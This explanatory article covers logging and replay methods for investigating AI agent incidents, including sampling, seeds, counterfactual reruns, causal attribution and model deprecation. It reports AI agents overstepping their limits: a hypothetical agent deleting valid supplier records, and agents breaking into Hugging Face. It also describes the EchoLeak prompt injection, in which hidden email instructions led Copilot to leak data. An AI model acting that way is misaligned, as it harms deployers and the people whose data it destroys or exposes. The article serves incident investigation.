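# Logging obligations for replaying AI agent incidents

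## How an agent run works and what an investigator asks of it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task by using tools such as a database, a web browser or a payment service. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists refunds, cancelled orders, stock changes and software edits among the actions agents now take. When such an action causes harm, investigators depend on records that someone chose or was obliged to keep. A logging obligation is a duty to keep such records, and it can come from a statute, a contract or a technical standard. The record may be only a list of actions with their times, or it may hold enough for investigators to restart the agent from an earlier point, either to reproduce the same events or to change one thing and see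 whether the harm still follows.

### One run, step by step

An agent run is one episode of an agent's work, from the instruction to the final answer, and it usually takes many separate calls to the model. The model retains nothing between calls; *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes current models as stateless. The harness, which is the software around the model, gives the run its continuity. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness's many jobs include deciding what the model sees and which tools it may call, returning the results of those calls, and stopping the run.

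The context is everything the model receives in one call: the system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every task), the messages so far, descriptions of the tools, results of earlier tool calls and any documents the harness has fetched. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows how the harness builds the context in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness places four things ahead of the user's first request: general instructions, a list of tools with their parameters, a text on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the current working directory. OpenAI's server then sets the order of the opening parts and supplies the system message. Even the first context therefore contains text that the user did not write.

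The server then converts the text into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next, and a piece of code called the sampler draws one at random. The drawn token joins the sequence, and the process repeats until the sampler draws an end marker.

Suppose the candidates are *delete* with probability 0.6, *keep* with 0.3 and *ask* with 0.1. The sampling parameters control how one of them is drawn. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T), so at T = 0.5 *delete* rises to about 0.78 and *ask* falls to about 0.02. Near T = 0, almost all the probability goes to the most likely token. Top-p keeps only the most likely tokens, up to the point where their combined probability passes a threshold. A threshold of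 0.8 would remove *ask*.

The sampler uses a random number generator to choose. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same series of random numbers. If the next number between 0 and 1 is 0.55, it falls in the first 60 per cent of the range and the sampler picks *delete*. If the number had been 0.95, the sampler would have picked *ask*, and a person might have stopped the deletion.

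The finished output is either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, a short structured text with the tool's name and its arguments. The harness executes the call, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write a whole run as one sequence:

C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

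Here C₁ is the first context, G_k is the model's output at step k, R_k is the tool results that follow, and ⊕ denotes concatenation. Each output depends on everything before it, so an odd tool result early in the run can affect an action fifty steps later.

That notation assumes that the harness never removes anything, which is often untrue in long runs. Bolin writes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and that the model accepts only a limited number of tokens in each call to it. To stay within that limit, Codex compacts the history by replacing old items with a shorter, partly encrypted list. The harness also receives the model's reasoning as a readable summary plus an encrypted block. Other agents keep notes in files outside the context and reload them later, a technique Anthropic recommends for long tasks. If two agents share a folder, one agent's notes can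 end up in the other's context.

### Two purchasing agents

Suppose a manufacturer runs two purchasing agents, A and B, on the same model and harness. An employee asks A to remove duplicates from the supplier register. A removes them but also deletes the records of suppliers the firm still buys from. It then leaves a note in a shared workspace that suppliers without an order in the past twelve months are inactive and can be deleted. That afternoon, a second employee asks B to prepare the register for a price review. B reads the note, looks up some order dates and deletes more valid records. The firm finds out days later, when it cannot pay a supplier that is no longer in the register.

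The manufacturer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an agent in its own work or service. It can see whatever its harness sends, receives and executes. The model provider, the company that develops the model or runs it for others, can see the contexts that reach its servers and everything the model generates there, but it knows only what the tool results contain about the supplier register. The company that operates the register's database sees the requests to that database, and the two employees see their own instructions and the agents' final messages. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar division, though it uses "deployer" for whoever operates the system and serves it to users, which is often the model provider. People disagree about which of these parties should hold the records.

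### What happened

An investigator at the manufacturer needs to find out what happened, which step or input caused it, and whether it would have happened otherwise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked for much the same after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's questions cover the models and safeguards involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether separate instances colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further under different circumstances. METR also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models themselves.

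An ordinary log of actions is usually enough to answer the first question. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers models through a service called Bedrock and logs calls to it in CloudTrail. The sample entry in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* includes the caller's identity, the time, the IP address and the model's name. The response field is empty and the prompt is absent. For streamed answers, a second entry adds token counts. One example lists 18,694 input tokens and 356 output tokens, so an investigator can tell how large the context was but not what it contained. AWS also offers a log of full requests and responses, but its *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes this log as "disabled by default".

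By comparing CloudTrail with the database's audit trail, the investigator can establish that B's account deleted a certain record at 14:07, a minute after a call to a certain model. If the shared workspace also logs file access, the investigator can see that B opened A's note that day. None of these logs show whether the note's text was still in B's context when B issued the deletion.

### Which step or input caused it

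Several explanations fit the logged facts equally well. B may have followed A's note. The system prompt, which both agents share, may include an instruction to keep the register short, or the description of the delete tool may make deletions seem easy to undo. The database may have returned an incomplete order history. Or the model may tend to treat quiet suppliers as defunct, in which case A and B made the same mistake independently and the note did not cause B's.

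*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors (training, system prompt, harness code), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent encountered) and "cognitive errors", which are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or execute. Its test case is EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories describe the attack but don't show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or distinguished them and complied anyway. To determine which happened, Ezell and colleagues want the email as the system ingested it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning.

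A full transcript of B's run would narrow down the possible causes, since it would show the note in the context and what B did next. It would also make it easy to blame the wrong step. Shah (2026) argues in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step that executes a harmful action is usually not the one that decided on it. For example, B's deletion at step 40 may carry out a plan from step 12. Shah reports that the best AI judges pick the decisive step about 14 per cent of the time on Who&When, a standard benchmark for this task.

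In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) make the more basic objection that nobody can tell from a finished transcript what caused the failure and what merely accompanied it. B read the note and then deleted records, but the transcript could look the same if B had acted on the system prompt alone. The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either, because, as Ezell and colleagues caution, it does not always match the process that produced the action.

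Transcripts are still useful, and ReplayRCA gives some idea of how useful. Canale and Soulis built a simulated back office for an online retailer and collected 62 runs in which an agent repeatedly failed at refunds, product recalls or stock corrections. Thirteen models each read the complete runs and proposed one replacement action at one step in each run. The researchers restored the office to its state before that step, inserted the new action and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. As a placebo, they did the same with the agent's own action, so that a lucky second try would not count as a good diagnosis. The best-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate 51.3 percentage points above the placebo, but no model repaired five of the failures. When the researchers made a strong model intervene only at the last step, its score dropped by 17.1 points, which supports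 Shah's warning about the step that does the damage. A careful reader can therefore often find a place where a different action would have helped, but the reruns were needed to show which proposals were right. Canale and Soulis add that an effective repair need not coincide with the original cause.

### Whether it would have happened otherwise

Researchers already tend to define the decisive step counterfactually, as the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that some of them then estimate it by reading the log. An investigator can instead remove the note from B's context, restart B from that point and see whether the outcome changes.

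A single rerun proves little, because agents vary widely from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times per set-up on 500 software tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Runs with identical settings often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Results varied even at temperature 0, which in theory removes chance. One agent solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9 per cent at least once but only 15.5 per cent every time. If B leaves the register alone in a single rerun without the note, it might also have done so in a rerun with the note.

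What the investigator can estimate is a difference between two probabilities:

effect of the note = P(B deletes valid records | note) − P(B deletes valid records | no note)

If B deletes valid records in 18 of 20 reruns with the note and in 4 of 20 without it, the note made the deletions much more likely. If the counts are 18 and 17, the investigator would instead suspect the model, the harness and the instructions, which A and B share.

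A court might press a narrower question: would B have deleted the records in this very run, with the luck of the draw exactly as it was? Chatzi and colleagues show what that takes. Reusing the seed is not enough, because the edited text has a different number of tokens and the random numbers then land on different positions. Their method stores the state of the random number generator at every token and chooses each token by the rule

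tᵢ = the token t with the largest value of log dᵢ(t) + uᵢ(t)

where dᵢ(t) is the model's probability for token t at position i and uᵢ(t) is a random number for that token. The investigator keeps the u values, changes the context and lets the probabilities shift. If the sampler picked the first of two tokens at odds of 0.6 to 0.4 and the edit moves the odds to 0.7 to 0.3, the rule picks the first token again. Other samplers can produce the same probabilities and yet give a different answer about the altered case, so the investigator must also know which sampling method the provider used.

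The investigator also has to define "otherwise". A had already deleted records before B started, and B may have noticed the gaps. Removing the note while leaving the register as B found it measures the effect of the note alone. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that an edited history and a damaged database may together form a situation that could never have arisen. To measure the effect of everything A did, the investigator has to restart from before A's first deletion, or both restore the register and remove the note.

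## Three kinds of replay and the records each needs

Restarting B without A's note is one of three procedures that people call replay, and the three need different records.

Playback steps through a run using its recorded model outputs and tool results, without calling the model. It can show the order of events and exactly what was in B's context when B issued a deletion, but not whether the model would produce that deletion again.

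Re-execution calls the same model again on the recorded contexts and compares the new outputs with the old ones. If they match, the record very probably contains everything that determined the outputs, and the model is very probably the same one that produced the originals. If they differ, the provider may have changed the model, the record may have a gap, or the sampler may have drawn a different token. Because re-execution does not vary the inputs, it cannot show which parts of them caused the outputs and which were merely present.

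In a counterfactual rerun, the investigator restarts the run from a recorded state with one thing changed, then compares the outcome with those of reruns without the change. Only this kind of replay tests whether a particular factor caused the incident. It is also the most demanding kind, because it needs an environment that can respond to the agent's new actions.

### Playback

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source harness designed around playback. ActiveGraph treats the log as the master copy, whereas most harnesses write one as a by-product. It records every goal, model call, tool result and change to the agent's working data as an event in an append-only list. Each event has an identifier, a type, its content, the actor that produced it, a time and the identifier of any event that triggered it. The software computes the working data from this list,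 so anyone who has the list can rebuild the data as of any event.

During playback, the harness code runs again, but instead of calling the model, it computes a hash of each request, a short value that changes if any character of the request changes. The hash covers the system message, user messages, model identifier, tool definitions and required output format. If the log holds a response under the same hash, the harness uses that response. It retrieves tool results the same way, using a hash of the tool's name and arguments.

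ActiveGraph has two modes for handling requests with no recorded match. In permissive mode, the default when loading a run, the software sends the request to the live model and records the answer as a new event. In strict mode, it compares each event with the recorded one and stops with an error at the first difference. An investigator should use strict mode, since permissive mode can mix new model output into what looks like a replay of the original run. Strict mode also exposes harness code that reads the clock or generates its own random numbers. Nakajima forbids both, but the software catches violations only when playback fails.

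ActiveGraph's demonstration researches three companies and produces 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs give byte-identical logs, but the demonstration uses stored responses from the start, so it tests the bookkeeping and not a live model. Nakajima's guarantee covers only playing back an existing log, and a fresh run may go differently.

A fingerprint alone can also be too little. If B looks up a supplier, deletes it and looks it up again, the two lookups have the same tool name and arguments but different results. SymTrace, a recording system that Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built for groups of cooperating agents, therefore checks the position of a request as well as its content. It stores each run as a bundle:

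S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩

T is the task, s₀ the initial state and c the configuration. G records the dependencies between events, O records their order, and R records every request to a model or tool with its response. For a model call, R includes the messages, the model's settings, the tool descriptions and the expected response format. If a request differs from the recorded one, playback stops there and does not search further down the log for a better match.

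*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) solves the problem by counting calls. Its software saves the input and output each time the agent calls a model, calls a tool or makes a routing decision, along with metadata such as the model version and sampling parameters. It numbers the calls at each of these boundaries, so during replay the third model call receives the third recorded answer. An extra or missing call raises an error, but two swapped calls can go undetected if the counts stay the same. Recording took 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per call, and 20 replays of the test runs showed no divergence. As in Nakajima's demonstration, the models were simulated.

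Chronicle can also run part of the software live. In one of its six test incidents, a trading tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, in response to a request for about $1,000. Chawla and Koul fed the recorded order to a new version of the tool that capped trade size, and it blocked the order. In all six incidents, the test failed the faulty tool and passed the corrected one. They then planted 192 small faults in the corrected tools, and the tests caught 51. Another 110 did not change the tools' behavior on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. The remaining 31 changed only details that the tests did not check. None of the missed faults let the recorded unsafe action through.

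The manufacturer could use this method to find out whether an approval check on the delete tool would have stopped B's recorded deletion. This requires no model calls, but the recorded responses cannot show what B would have done after the refusal.

### Re-execution

The simplest form of re-execution sends each recorded context back to the model and compares the new answer with the recorded one. It is better to do this call by call than to let the agent continue from its new answers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp let a hosted model continue that way, 52 of 56 calls had already diverged from the original path, so only about one call per run was comparable. If every call receives its recorded context, an early deviation does not affect later comparisons, and the investigator needs no working copy of the supplier register.

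Shah found that a local model repeats its output exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. Hosted models often do not, partly because the arithmetic varies with how the provider's servers group requests. Because a replay may not be faithful, Shah's Causal Agent Replay reports an action-match rate.

SymTrace reports a larger test, in which Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs on web tasks from three agent frameworks. They played each run back to the step where human annotators had located the failure, then let the live model continue with nothing changed. The same failure recurred in 80.78 per cent of attempts, against 67.97 per cent when they restarted the whole task. It recurred in all three attempts in 52.43 per cent of cases, against 41.42 per cent with a full restart. Playback's advantage over restarting was about 10 percentage points when it supplied only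 two or three steps and about 26 points when it supplied nine or more. An AI judge decided whether two failures were the same, and an audit suggested that up to 7 per cent of its verdicts could be wrong.

Some failures to reproduce had nothing to do with the model. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered the original request but rejected the replayed one with a "too many requests" error. If the agent makes more than one call, the investigator has to control the tools as well.

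Replay can be informative even when the model's output varies between runs. Suppose the investigator sends the context of B's first deletion to the model 100 times. If the model chooses to delete 97 times, B was very likely to delete at that point, whereas if it does so only 3 times, the deletion was an unlikely outcome. The count doesn't show which part of the context made deletion likely.

### Restoring the world before changing it

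After a change, the recorded tool results soon stop being useful. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed the option that a web-browsing agent had chosen in its first step and let it continue. One step later, the original and altered runs selected the same page element in only 28.1 per cent of pairs, and the pages they had reached had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical. The altered run requests pages and data that the original never requested, so it needs tools that can return them.

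Those tools must also start from the right state. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as things a text history cannot reconstruct. Luan and colleagues add that playing back a success message does not repeat the action behind it. If the log contains "record deleted", playback shows B that message, but the record is still in the test copy of the register. The investigator has to restore a snapshot from the right moment or repeat the earlier deletions on the copy.

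Canale and Soulis executed every recorded action again in their simulated shop and checked that each result was identical, byte for byte, before they changed anything. This works because the shop is fully deterministic. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed how a restoration can go wrong in an environment where tool calls fail at random. They restored snapshots at 24 points and continued from each with a fixed script. Five copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when 5 per cent of calls failed, and at 20 when 20 per cent failed. The snapshots lacked the position in the series of random numbers that decided which calls would fail. When the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

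The final task result was the same in every case, so checking only the results would have missed the fault. No model took part, and nobody yet knows how much such a gap would change an agent's behaviour. Investigators should still compare a restored state with the original run, because two restored copies can share the same error.

Reruns also need a control like Canale and Soulis's placebo, in which they restarted their failed runs at a random step with the agent's own action. Of those continuations, 27.7 per cent succeeded. When Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

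The control has to start at the same step as the altered rerun. In one of Canale and Soulis's cases, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an incomplete email. Seven of the thirteen diagnosing models proposed a corrected email at step 43 that worked in five of five reruns, compared with one of five for the original action. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and all five reruns failed, while three of five succeeded with the agent's original action at that step. Without the control, the change would seem to have had no effect, when it actually made the outcome worse.

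### Finding the decisive step

Causal Agent Replay, or CAR, turns such reruns into a method for finding the step that caused a failure. Shah writes a run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

At step k, the agent decides from the state s_k, its full context at that point. The model samples the action a_k from the distribution π(· | s_k), and the tool returns the result o_k. The investigator supplies a rule that assigns a score y between 0 and 1. For B, y could be 1 if the agent deleted a valid record and 0 otherwise.

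CAR can intervene on a run in five ways:

- *do_resample* draws the action at step k again, from the same model and the same state.
- *do_action* forces a particular action at step k.
- *do_observation* replaces the result that a tool returned.
- *do_context* edits the history at step k.
- *do_policy* switches to another model from step k onward.

A's note reached B as the result of opening a file, so *do_observation* is the natural way to replace it. The search for the decisive step uses *do_resample*. CAR keeps all actions before step k as recorded, draws step k again and lets the agent continue to the end. It does this K times and counts the bad endings. For a run that ended badly, the effect of step k is

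effect(k) = 1 − P(bad | do_resample(k))

If 40 of 100 continuations from step 12 end badly, the effect of step 12 is 0.60. CAR reports confidence intervals for both the proportion and the effect.

These effects are easy to misread because redrawing step k also redraws every later step. In a three-step run where only the middle step matters and the model gets it wrong 40 per cent of the time, redrawing the middle step gives an effect of 0.60. Redrawing the irrelevant first step also gives 0.60, because the middle step is redrawn too. Redrawing the last step changes nothing. Shah's point-of-commitment rule resolves the tie by choosing the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, which is the last point at which a new decision could have saved the run. In a synthetic test of this shape, CAR identified the middle step correctly. With few reruns, however, the intervals are wide, and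 the rule could miss a late step with a small effect and choose one that is too early.

Some failures have joint causes. B might delete valid records only if it misreads the order dates at one step and skips a confirmation at another. If the investigator keeps one mistake in place and corrects the other, the failure disappears, so each mistake seems fully responsible and the effects add up to about 2. If the investigator redraws both steps, the failure mostly disappears anyway, and neither mistake seems to matter. Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors:

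φᵢ = average over all orderings of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is the set of steps that come before step i in a given ordering. The value v(S) is the probability of a bad ending when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the agent resamples its actions at all the other steps. CAR estimates the average from a random sample of orderings because the number of possible sets doubles with each additional step.

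Shah tested this on a synthetic case with three steps, which ends badly only if two of them both go wrong. The third is irrelevant. The exact total to be shared is 1 − q² = 0.91, where q = 0.3 is the chance that a redrawn step goes wrong. The probability of failure is 0.09 with neither of the two steps held at its recorded action, 0.3 with one held, and 1 with both held. A step therefore adds 0.21 if it comes first in the ordering and 0.70 if it comes second, an average of 0.455. CAR's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third, with a sum of 0.909. The single-step method would give 0.91 for the first step and 0.70 for the second, a sum of 1.61, which is well above the total to be shared. The point-of-commitment rule would name only the second step, although both were necessary.

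Shah validated CAR only on synthetic cases with known answers. The demonstrations use mocked tools, which return prepared results and change nothing outside the program. Shah excludes real tools with side effects from the paper's scope. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that the paper gives no figure for the action-match rate and never compares a restored run with the original. If an AI judge scores the outcomes, its mistakes also affect the estimates, so Shah prefers fixed rules.

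The number of reruns also limits the method. Testing three kinds of change at each of 60 steps, with 100 reruns per change, would take 18,000 reruns. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a small program to predict which events are worth testing. On kinds of runs that were not in its training data, its five suggestions captured 93 per cent of the events that full replay ranked highest, compared with 73 per cent for an earlier version. An investigator could use such a program to decide where to start, but would still need reruns to establish a cause.

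### Did A's note cause B's deletions?

The figures in this example are invented. The investigator restores the register to its state when B opened A's note, with A's deletions already made. The investigator then runs B 100 times with A's note and 100 times with a neutral note about office hours. The two notes have the same length and position, so a difference between the two groups comes from the notes' content. B deletes valid records in 62 runs with A's note and in 8 with the neutral one.

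The Wilson interval, which Shah also uses, shows how precise these rates are. For a rate p in n runs it is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The intervals are 52 to 71 per cent with A's note and 4 to 15 per cent with the neutral note. They are far apart, and the difference of 54 percentage points has an interval of roughly 42 to 64. A's note made the deletions much more likely.

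If replacing the note had made little difference, the investigator would have changed the things the two agents share, one at a time. The table shows in how many of 100 reruns B deletes valid records. These figures are also invented.

| What B receives | If A's note misled B | If the shared prompt is at fault | If the shared model is at fault |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything as recorded | 62 | 62 | 62 |
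| Neutral note | 8 | 60 | 61 |
| Prompt without the instruction to keep the register short | 57 | 9 | 59 |
| A different model | 48 | 55 | 7 |

A drop in the last row points to a general flaw in the model only if the other two changes made little difference, because a different model may also be less inclined to trust a note or follow a bad instruction.

The neutral note and the edited prompt might each reduce the number of deletions. Suppose there are 62 deletions per 100 runs with both the note and the instruction, 8 with the instruction alone, 9 with the note alone and 5 with neither. Most of the deletions then occur only when both are present, and Shah's method of dividing responsibility among steps can also be applied to the note and the instruction. It attributes 29 of the 57 additional deletions to the note and 28 to the instruction. Fixing either one would prevent most of the harm.

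The investigator can also keep the note's wording and change only its stated author. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning. If B relies on the note because another agent wrote it, the firm has a problem with how its agents share information, and deleting this one note won't solve it. None of this explains A's deletions, because A had no note to read, so A needs its own reruns.

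### How often, and in this very run

The 62 and the 8 measure how often B would delete valid records under each condition, but they do not settle a court's narrower question about the run that did the damage. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) stresses this distinction between an intervention, which produces new, unrelated samples from a changed system, and a counterfactual in the strict sense, which concerns a sample that already exists.

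The rates do narrow down the answer. Think of each possible run as one complete set of random draws. Out of 100 sets, 62 lead to deletion with A's note and 8 with the neutral note. Even if all 8 are among the 62, the other 54 would have turned out differently. So the chance that B's actual run would have spared the records is at least 54/62, or 87 per cent, and it may be 100 per cent. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) gives the formal definition of this quantity, the probability of necessity:

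PN = P(Y_x′ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

It is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives the tightest possible bounds on it from frequencies, without knowledge of the mechanism. The bounds assume that B's run was an ordinary member of the group that the reruns represent, and any uncertainty in the rates makes the bounds uncertain too. With the least favourable ends of the two intervals, 52 and 15 per cent, the lower bound falls to 71 per cent.

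A weaker effect gives wide bounds. If the neutral note had led to 40 deletions, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 35 to 97 per cent. More reruns would not narrow this range; the investigator would have to hold the original random draws fixed.

The token rule from Chatzi and colleagues adds a random number to each token's log probability and picks the token with the highest total. If these numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative form is F(x) = exp(−exp(−x)), each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gives it. All the randomness comes from these numbers, so when they are fixed, a changed context leads to one definite output. For each token, the provider has to store the state of the random number generator, which is only 16 whole numbers in PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks.

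If the provider kept no generator states, an investigator can use the method of Ravfogel and colleagues. It uses the recorded text and the model's probabilities to sample random numbers that would have produced exactly that text, then applies those numbers to the changed case. The result is a range of runs that fit the record, and the investigator cannot tell which of them matches the actual draws.

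The Gumbel rule adds an assumption called counterfactual stability. If the edited context changes the probabilities from d to d′, the sampler does not switch from token t to token t′ as long as

d′(t)/d(t) ≥ d′(t′)/d(t′)

In other words, a token displaces the original one only if its probability has risen relative to the original's. The model's probabilities do not imply this condition, though it seems reasonable. Suppose the probabilities for *delete*, *keep* and *ask* are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with A's note and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 with the neutral note. A simple sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as the token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a random number. If the order is *delete*, *keep*, *ask*, a third of the draws that led to deletion with A's note would also lead to deletion with the neutral note. If the order is *keep*,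 *delete*, *ask*, none would. Both samplers reproduce the model's probabilities exactly, so no number of ordinary reruns could distinguish them.

So the answer about B's particular run is a fact about the machine only if the provider used a known sampler and kept its state. Otherwise, it depends partly on which sampler the investigator chooses. Chatzi and colleagues also warn that top-p sampling, which many services offer, can break the stability guarantee. In their experiments, however, the altered text still stayed closer to the original than ordinary reruns did.

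Agents raise a further difficulty, because the same token can mean different things in different situations. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and confronting a lion in another. Fixed random numbers favour option 2 again, even though the original choice was cautious and the new one is reckless. The paper's method instead sorts actions by meaning, for instance into cautious and bold, and carries the category over to the changed case. It needs only samples from the model, not its internal probabilities. But someone has to choose the categories, and the answer concerns a group of similar actions rather than the exact action B took.

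Fixing the random draws stops being meaningful over a long run, because once the altered B makes a different tool call, the random number for the three-hundredth token applies to a different sentence. Shah leaves the question of how diverging runs could share random numbers to future work. The method is most convincing for a single model call, such as the one in which B decided to delete.

A replay record, the full set of data that a given kind of replay requires, therefore differs a good deal between the three procedures.

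| Data | Playback | Re-execution | Counterfactual rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs, in order | Needed | Needed for comparison | Needed up to the change |
| Tool calls and results, in order | Needed | Needed as part of the contexts | Needed up to the change |
| Full context of each call | Needed to check that responses match requests | Needed | Needed at the restart point |
| Harness code and settings | Needed to run the harness again, not to read the record | Not needed if the recorded contexts are complete | Needed |
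| Access to the same model, with its identifier and sampling parameters | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Seed or generator state | Not needed | Needed for an exact match | Needed only for the question about this very run |
| State of databases, files and other outside systems | Not needed | Not needed when each call receives its recorded context | Needed at the restart point, including random number streams, with safe copies of the tools |
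| Number of runs | One | One to look for a match, many to estimate a rate | Many with the change and many without |

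## Whether the context, settings, seed and model name are enough

Much of that data is laborious to collect, so a deployer might prefer to log only the context, sampling parameters, seed and model identifier. That record may not be enough to repeat the run later. In *Chat*, the reference for one of the interfaces through which programs call its models, OpenAI writes that with the seed setting, "repeated requests with the same seed and parameters should return the same result", but immediately adds that it does not guarantee this.

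The context, settings, seed and model name are enough to replay a run only if five conditions hold. The model name must refer to one fixed model, and that model must still be available. The seed must fix the random draws, and the server must do its arithmetic the same way each time. The databases, web pages and other agents that the run interacted with must also respond as they did before.

### One name, several models

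A provider can point a short name, or alias, at one model today and at another later. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5.6 guide that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model named gpt-5.6-sol. If B's log contains only the alias, the investigator also needs to know which model it pointed to when the request was made.

Dated names such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 leave less doubt about which model ran. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone asks whether the alias gpt-5-mini will keep working after that dated version shuts down, and if so, which model it will reach. OpenAI's deprecation list gives both names the same shutdown date, so this alias is due to stop working too. That doesn't settle what happens to other aliases. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* treats claude-opus-4-5 as another name for claude-opus-4-5-20251101, but lists newer models such as claude-opus-5-5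 under names without dates.

Even a dated name does not specify how the provider runs the model. To save memory and time, a provider can store the model's weights, the numbers set during training, with fewer digits. This technique, called quantisation, slightly changes the model's probabilities. The names in the two companies' lists do not specify a precision, so a provider could serve a quantised variant under the same name, and a customer would have trouble noticing.

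OpenAI's Chat interface can return a code named *system_fingerprint* that represents the configuration of the servers. OpenAI says the code changes when a customer changes the request parameters, and also when the company updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which may happen a few times a year. An investigator who resends a request with identical parameters and receives a different fingerprint therefore knows that the server configuration has changed. The investigator can't tell from the code what changed, and can't restore the old configuration.

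An investigator also needs to know how the model was served. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes Fast and Ultrafast modes for GPT-6 Astra in addition to the ordinary one, and the model name alone does not identify which mode served a call. According to the Chat reference, the service tier can also differ from the one the customer requested. The response includes the tier that the server used, so the harness should log that value instead of the requested tier.

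A deployer can record the dated model name, the fingerprint, the cloud platform and the service tier for every call. Only the provider can record what these labels stand for: a hash of the weights, their numerical precision, the version of the serving software and the type of chip. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can record all of this itself.

### The model may no longer be available

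Knowing which model answered is of limited use if nobody can call it any more. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. On 23 November 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. Claude Opus 4.1, whose identifier carries the date 5 August 2025, retired on 5 August 2026. Anthropic says it has historically deprecated most models around a year after their release. Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages have their own retirement schedules, so the same model may remain available a little longer on another platform.

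OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants, such as those for its coding agent Codex. Notice for preview models can be as short as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026. When a model shuts down, the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it do too.

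Suppose B deletes the supplier records a day before the provider of its model announces that it will retire the model in 60 days. The manufacturer discovers the deletion some days later, spends a few weeks restoring its register and then hires an investigator, who has perhaps a month left for reruns. If a supplier sues the following year, the court's expert can't rerun the model at all. The manufacturer can reduce this loss by sending the recorded contexts to the model many times while it is still available and saving the answers. These answers preserve evidence of how likely B was to delete the records in the original situation. But every counterfactual question needs its own altered context, and nobody can foresee all the questions a court will ask.

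In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists, even after the models are retired. It says it still retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to their number. The commitment does not guarantee access to retired models. Anthropic still offers Claude Opus 3, which retired in January 2026, through its programming interface on request, but says it is not committing to do the same for every model.

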